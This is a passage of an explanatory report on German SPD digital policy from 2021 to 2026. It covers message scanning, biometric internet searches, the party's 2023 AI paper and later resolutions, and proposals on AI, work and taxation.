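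Scanning is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption, because the software has to read a message on the sender's phone before the phone encrypts it. IAPP's *Germany's incoming government to favor encryption* reports that Zimmermann opposed back doors for this purpose in late 2021. The SPD's parliamentary group kept that position after the change of government, and was more faithful to the coalition agreement on this than the party's own minister. In autumn 2025 the group's deputy leader, Sonja Eichwede, called monitoring private communication without suspicion "the wrong approach", according to heise online's *Spahn*.

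### Biometric searches in the 2024 security package

In August 2024 a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen. The coalition responded with a "security package" that tightened asylum and weapons law and gave the police new biometric powers. Investigators would be able to use software to compare a suspect's photo with pictures publicly available online. A match in a stranger's holiday photo might reveal where the suspect had been and with whom. The software would have to process the faces of very many people who had done nothing wrong to find such a match.

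Digital rights groups strongly opposed the measures. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen* (2024), an open letter to members of parliament, called them disproportionate and objected to the record speed of the procedure. D64, a digital policy association close to the SPD, demanded a ban on both live and retrospective facial recognition. Critics also saw a conflict with the AI Act. The Act forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and searching the internet for a face is difficult without something like such a database.

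The coalition groups narrowed the bill in parliament. The Green member Misbah Khan's *Persönliche Erklärung zum Sicherheitspaket* lists the changes she thought important: the police could use the search only for the most serious crimes, such as murder or forming a terrorist organisation, and the federal data protection commissioner would have considerable powers of control. The FDP-Fraktion's *Infopapier zu den Änderungen im Sicherheitspaket* (2024) adds that witnesses would be exempt, that the whole law would comply with the AI Act and that independent researchers would evaluate it. These limits meant fewer searches, but each search would still involve as many faces as before.

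The Bundestag passed the package of two laws on 18 October 2024. One of them, the *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), would have allowed biometric searches of internet images. The Bundesrat refused its consent to that law the same day, largely because states led by the Christian Democrats thought it too weak, and it never took effect. Such searches would undermine the coalition parties' promise to guarantee anonymity on the internet, though supporters could argue that the coalition agreement had ruled out biometric surveillance of public spaces, not searches for individual suspects. In 2026 the left-wing daily junge Welt reported on new drafts from the government of Christian Democrats and SPD that would allow these searches.

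Esken made none of these SPD statements on data retention, message scanning or biometric searches. The statements from before June 2025 show where Faeser and the parliamentary group stood while Esken co-led the party. Esken opposed state spyware in 2021, so it is plausible that she had doubts about some of these plans, but this does not establish her position on any of them.

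## How did SPD texts treat AI after ChatGPT, and what has lasted?

The digital section of the SPD's 2021 programme mentioned AI by name once. In November 2022, SPD members discussed digital sovereignty at a party debate convention in Berlin. A few weeks later, on 30 November, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes fluent text on request. In 2023, the party devoted a chapter to AI.

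*Sozialdemokratische Digitalpolitik* (2023) is the SPD's fullest response to ChatGPT from Esken's time as co-leader. The 28-page paper covers topics from fibre-optic cables to patient records. On AI, the party was mainly concerned with who controls the technology and who profits from it. Its demands for human decisions and a fair share of the gains were still party policy in 2026. But seven months after the paper, a party conference adopted a resolution without its plans for compulsory data sharing and democratically controlled language models.

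The paper carries the party's name and the date May 2023, but lists no author, resolution number or approving body. It does not mention Esken. It covers several of her subjects, including digital education, scoring and the right to encryption, but by 2023 these were hardly hers alone. The right to encryption, for instance, was already in the 2021 coalition agreement.

### Suspicion of the "mystery" around ChatGPT

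In the paper's introduction, the SPD describes a growing feeling of lost control, which the "supposed" superior power of "so-called" AI had recently made worse. The party says it is convinced that politics can shape digital change. In section 3.5, on AI, it complains of hype and an "artificially created mystery" around ChatGPT, which it sees as signs of global technology companies' growing commercial interest.

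This is partly right, because a company can profit from seeming to own a machine that nobody quite understands. But a product can be powerful even if the company exaggerates what it can do. The SPD itself expected a great deal of the technology. The chapter on education compares access to the world's knowledge, and soon language models such as ChatGPT, with the invention of printing. The party also writes that ChatGPT began as an open and freely accessible project. That is at best half right, because people could use it free of charge but OpenAI never published the model behind it.

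The party's first two requirements for AI are transparency and freedom from discrimination. It wants effective enforcement bodies and rules that get stricter as the risk increases, much as its members of parliament did in the AI Act negotiations. It also supports trials of new uses, provided they do not weaken labour law.

The paper is vague about what transparency means. The SPD wants the algorithms used in medicine to be comprehensible. But a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and publishing them would not tell a patient why the system suspected a tumour. Esken's 2018 demand for open and independently checked data sets was more precise.

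The SPD's most ambitious proposal was for language models that serve the common good under democratic control. The party also wanted to support models for specific fields, such as health, education and the environment. It argued that Europe should not become as dependent on a few AI companies as it already was on a few platforms. For example, a hospital that uses an American company's model to write discharge letters has to accept that company's prices and terms. A publicly controlled model would give it an alternative.

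However, developers often build specialised models by adapting a large general one, so a German medical model might still be based on an American one. The SPD seems to have seen this problem, because it also wanted Europe to build the necessary models and infrastructure. It did not estimate the cost, choose an operator or explain whether parliament, an independent council or the users would exercise democratic control. It suggested cooperatives, non-profit companies and associations for public online spaces, and a language model could in principle have a similar owner.

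### Human in Command and a decision on a training grant

Under the paper's "Human in Command" principle, a person must have the last word on AI where necessary, above all when a decision affects someone's chances in life. The SPD adds that this person must be competent and "sovereign", which presumably means free to reject the AI's output.

Suppose a 54-year-old warehouse worker loses her job and asks the employment agency to pay for a course in elderly care. German law leaves many such grants to the agency's discretion. The agency's system, trained on ten years of old cases, estimates that she has a 30% chance of finding work after the course and recommends refusal because the threshold is 50%. The estimate may be low because employers used to turn older applicants away, in which case the system is recommending refusal because of past discrimination.

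A caseworker must now decide. To be competent, he has to know what the 30% measures and what it leaves out, such as a care home's existing promise to hire the woman. To be sovereign, he also has to be able to approve the course without getting into trouble. If he has five minutes for each file and must justify every departure from the recommendation in writing, he will usually follow it. In 2018, Esken had made a similar point about human sign-off.

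The SPD promised to create the legal and technical conditions for such decisions but did not say what they were. The AI Act has since supplied some of them. It classifies systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires that the person in charge be able to disregard or reverse the result, though it cannot give caseworkers more time to do so.

The issue has since become more pressing. A commission on reforming the welfare state, whose report the SPD-led labour ministry published, proposed using AI in discretionary decisions. In a 2026 Bundestag paper, members of parliament called this highly problematic because it may be impossible to trace how a system reached its result. Human in Command only partly answers that objection. A caseworker who cannot see why the system advised refusal has to reassess the case from the beginning, so the system saves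 very little work.

The principle allows automation where decisions require no judgement. An office could let software approve clear entitlements and have a person decide every refusal. That would fit the party's 2021 promise to pay benefits automatically where possible.

### Data sharing and the digital dividend

On companies' data, the SPD returned to the position it had given up in the coalition talks. It wanted to make it possible to share large or monopoly-like data holdings for the common good, and compulsory to do so where there is a public interest. The duty would cover the state and digital platforms as well as other companies. A city that wanted a navigation company's trip data to plan its buses would again have had a strong claim. As in 2021, the party did not define "large" or say who would determine the public interest.

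The *digital dividend* is the SPD's term for the gains from digital technology that it wants shared. The party argues that a few large corporations take most of the money, although public funding often helped produce the innovations and users contributed their data. It wants global digital companies to pay fairer taxes and employees to benefit through better pay, a right to mobile work and new models of working time such as a four-day week. The paper contains no formula for dividing the gains, and the party relies on unions and works councils to negotiate the division within companies.

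It also expresses the hope that automation will both give people more free time and relieve the shortage of skilled workers. These aims compete for the same saved working time. If ten employees each work five days a week and software saves a fifth of the work, 40 working days a week remain. The ten can each work four days, or eight of them can work five days while two fill vacancies elsewhere.

### The risks the paper leaves out

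The SPD worries about AI that discriminates or dehumanises, about dependence on a few companies, and about deepfakes and disinformation. It fears that digital technology will bring closer surveillance and more pressure at work. It also wants to stop companies from scoring consumers in ways that disadvantage some of them, which was one of Esken's main concerns in 2018.

The party does not discuss whether more advanced systems could escape human control, or whether people could use AI to develop weapons or break into computer networks. This was probably a choice, because the debate was hard to miss. In March 2023 an open letter signed by well-known researchers and entrepreneurs had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The phrase about AI's "supposed" power suggests that the SPD regarded such fears as part of the hype.

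The paper also does not discuss mass unemployment. It assumes throughout that Germany will have too few workers, and treats automation as a help. That was a reasonable view in 2023, when employers were complaining about vacancies, but it left the party with no plan for a fall in demand for labour.

### What delegates adopted in December 2023

The SPD conference of 8 to 10 December 2023 adopted *Zusammen für ein starkes Deutschland* (2023), a broad resolution on the economy with a long section on digital policy. Unlike the May paper, the resolution has a clear origin. The party executive moved it and delegates passed an amended version, so Esken, as co-chair, shared responsibility for the draft. She is not among the six people listed as individual supporters, but a co-chair had little need to be.

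| Subject | Paper of May 2023 | Resolution of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | Needed where someone's life chances are at stake | In public offices, a risk assessment settles where a human decides and where people can appeal |
| Language models | Models for specific fields, and models under democratic control | European funding for models for specific sectors |
| Companies' data | A duty to share large holdings in the public interest | Support for companies that use data jointly |
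| Working time | A four-day week as one possible model | Shorter hours for everyone without loss of pay, as a long-term goal |
| Security holes | The state must not withhold them | The state must neither keep them open nor use them |

The resolution was easier on companies than the paper had been. The SPD dropped the duty to share data, called the state the biggest data monopolist and demanded more openness from it. It still supported data trustees. In May it had cited EU digital laws as proof that Europe could subject global companies to democratic control, but now it praised the AI Act for strengthening Germany and Europe as a location for technology.

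The party expected generative AI to replace slow, complicated procedures in public offices and relieve staff. Each use would need a clear purpose and regular checks that the system still served it. The rule on human decisions is weaker than in May for the woman who wants to train as a carer, because an official could conclude from the risk assessment that her case does not need a human decision. The right to appeal is a gain for her if she learns why she was refused.

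The SPD was more candid than in May about who might miss out on the benefits of digitalisation. A nurse gains nothing from rules on working from home, and a cashier may like the machine that makes her job easier but wonder how long she will be needed. The party wanted compensation for people who cannot work flexibly, and a say for works councils before a company introduces AI. It also promised a separate law on employee data before the next election, but the coalition collapsed before passing one.

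The sentence on security holes comes closest to a position Esken had taken personally, since a state barred from using such holes would struggle to install the spyware she opposed in 2021. The resolution does not show whether she was involved in this passage.

### The coalition agreement of 2025

The coalition agreement that the SPD signed with the Christian Democrats in May 2025 emphasised building AI more than restraining it. The parties wanted to bring at least one of Europe's planned "AI gigafactories" (very large computing centres) to Germany and to reduce the AI Act's burden on business. They hoped for a "culture" of data sharing and kept the idea of data trustees. They also revived the biometric internet searches of the 2024 security package.

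Esken was on the SPD's main negotiating team and presented the result in April with Klingbeil and the leaders of the two conservative parties. Armand Zorn led the digital talks for the SPD. As in 2021, Esken's seat on the main team does not mean she wrote the digital passages.

### What her successors kept and changed

Klingbeil stayed on as co-chair beside Esken's successor, Bärbel Bas, according to the party's filing with the Bundeswahlleiterin (2025). Bas, who is also labour minister, has made AI at work one of her subjects. At the 2026 re:publica, a digital conference in Berlin, she said that Germany would not put its future in the hands of "some tech bros". She called for regulating AI and taxing the gains from it, and admitted that the coalition was deeply divided over AI.

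Bas expected AI to change jobs more than it destroyed them. She said early American studies had shown disadvantages for people starting their careers, but that these had not appeared in Germany so far. She wanted 65% of adults to take part in further training each year by 2030.

Her party's members of parliament were less relaxed about young workers. At a retreat in early September 2026, they adopted a position paper on good work in the age of AI. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion summed up its message in *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land* (2026) as no fear of AI, but co-determination, data protection and training for employees. The draft, which the dts news agency's *SPD will KI-Gewinne stärker besteuern* (2026) describes in more detail, was much more specific than the 2023 paper.

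Its most original idea was a guarantee for people entering the job market. If a larger company introduced AI and then had markedly fewer skilled entry-level jobs, it would have to create apprenticeships or paid programmes for beginners, or pay into a fund for its industry. This would clearly apply to an insurer that used to hire 40 graduates a year to process claims and, after introducing AI, hires ten. But the insurer could blame a weak economy, and an authority would struggle to prove that AI was the cause. A company could also avoid the duty by cutting the jobs before it introduced AI.

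In 2023 the party had wanted to turn the digital dividend into pay and free time. In the draft, it also wanted to use the dividend to finance the welfare state, because machines pay no income tax or social contributions. According to dts, possible sources included productivity gains from AI, an "AI dividend" and income from capital. It is hard to measure how much of a company's profit comes from AI, and a special levy might discourage firms from using it. The group was also proposing state-funded vouchers to help smaller businesses start using AI.

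One tax proposal already had the coalition's backing. In a July 2026 decision published by the Bundesregierung (2026), the coalition's leaders agreed that data centres need a different rule for dividing trade tax among municipalities. Municipalities share a company's trade tax mainly according to the wages it pays in each place, and data centres employ few people. If a company pays €50 million in wages and only €500,000 of that at its data centre, the town that hosts it gets about 1% of the tax base.

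The draft kept the substance of Human in Command by requiring that people, not machines, decide on hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. This requirement is narrower than the 2023 principle, which covered any decision about someone's life chances, but easier to turn into law. The group again demanded a law on employee data. Almost three years earlier, delegates had expected one within the parliamentary term.

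Some members still felt that the party lacked a plan. In *Künstliche Intelligenz strategisch sozialdemokratisch besetzen* (2026), a motion published by SPD Hamburg, a local branch asked for an overall concept that would combine competitiveness, secure jobs and training with a fair share of productivity gains for workers. The branch wanted this concept included in the next basic programme, the long-term statement of principles that stands above election programmes.

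The SPD took a step towards that programme in December 2026 with 111 theses by more than a hundred members. As Rudl reports in *So könnte die digitale soziale Marktwirtschaft aussehen* (2026), the first chapter on concrete policy is about the "digital revolution". It attacks the ideas of technology investors such as Peter Thiel, warns of "techno-fascism" and calls for a new economic order for the age of AI. The tone is far angrier than in 2023, when the party wrote of monopolies and threats to democracy but still trusted in European legislation.

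In the theses, the SPD calls EU laws such as the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, necessary but mere "repairs to the existing system". In 2023 it had cited the same two laws as evidence that Europe could control global companies. The positions are partly compatible, because a law can bind a company without changing the market that made it powerful, and the party had already complained in 2023 that digital profits went to a few corporations. But it no longer considers such regulation enough. According to Rudl, the theses attribute the concentration of power to the built-in logic of digital capitalism, which rules against individual abuses would not change.

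The theses are not yet party policy. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *SPD will mit 111 Thesen klären, wofür sie steht* describes them as an interim step to a basic programme due by the end of 2027. Sigmar Gabriel, a former party leader, has already attacked the draft, but over its wording on feminism, not technology.
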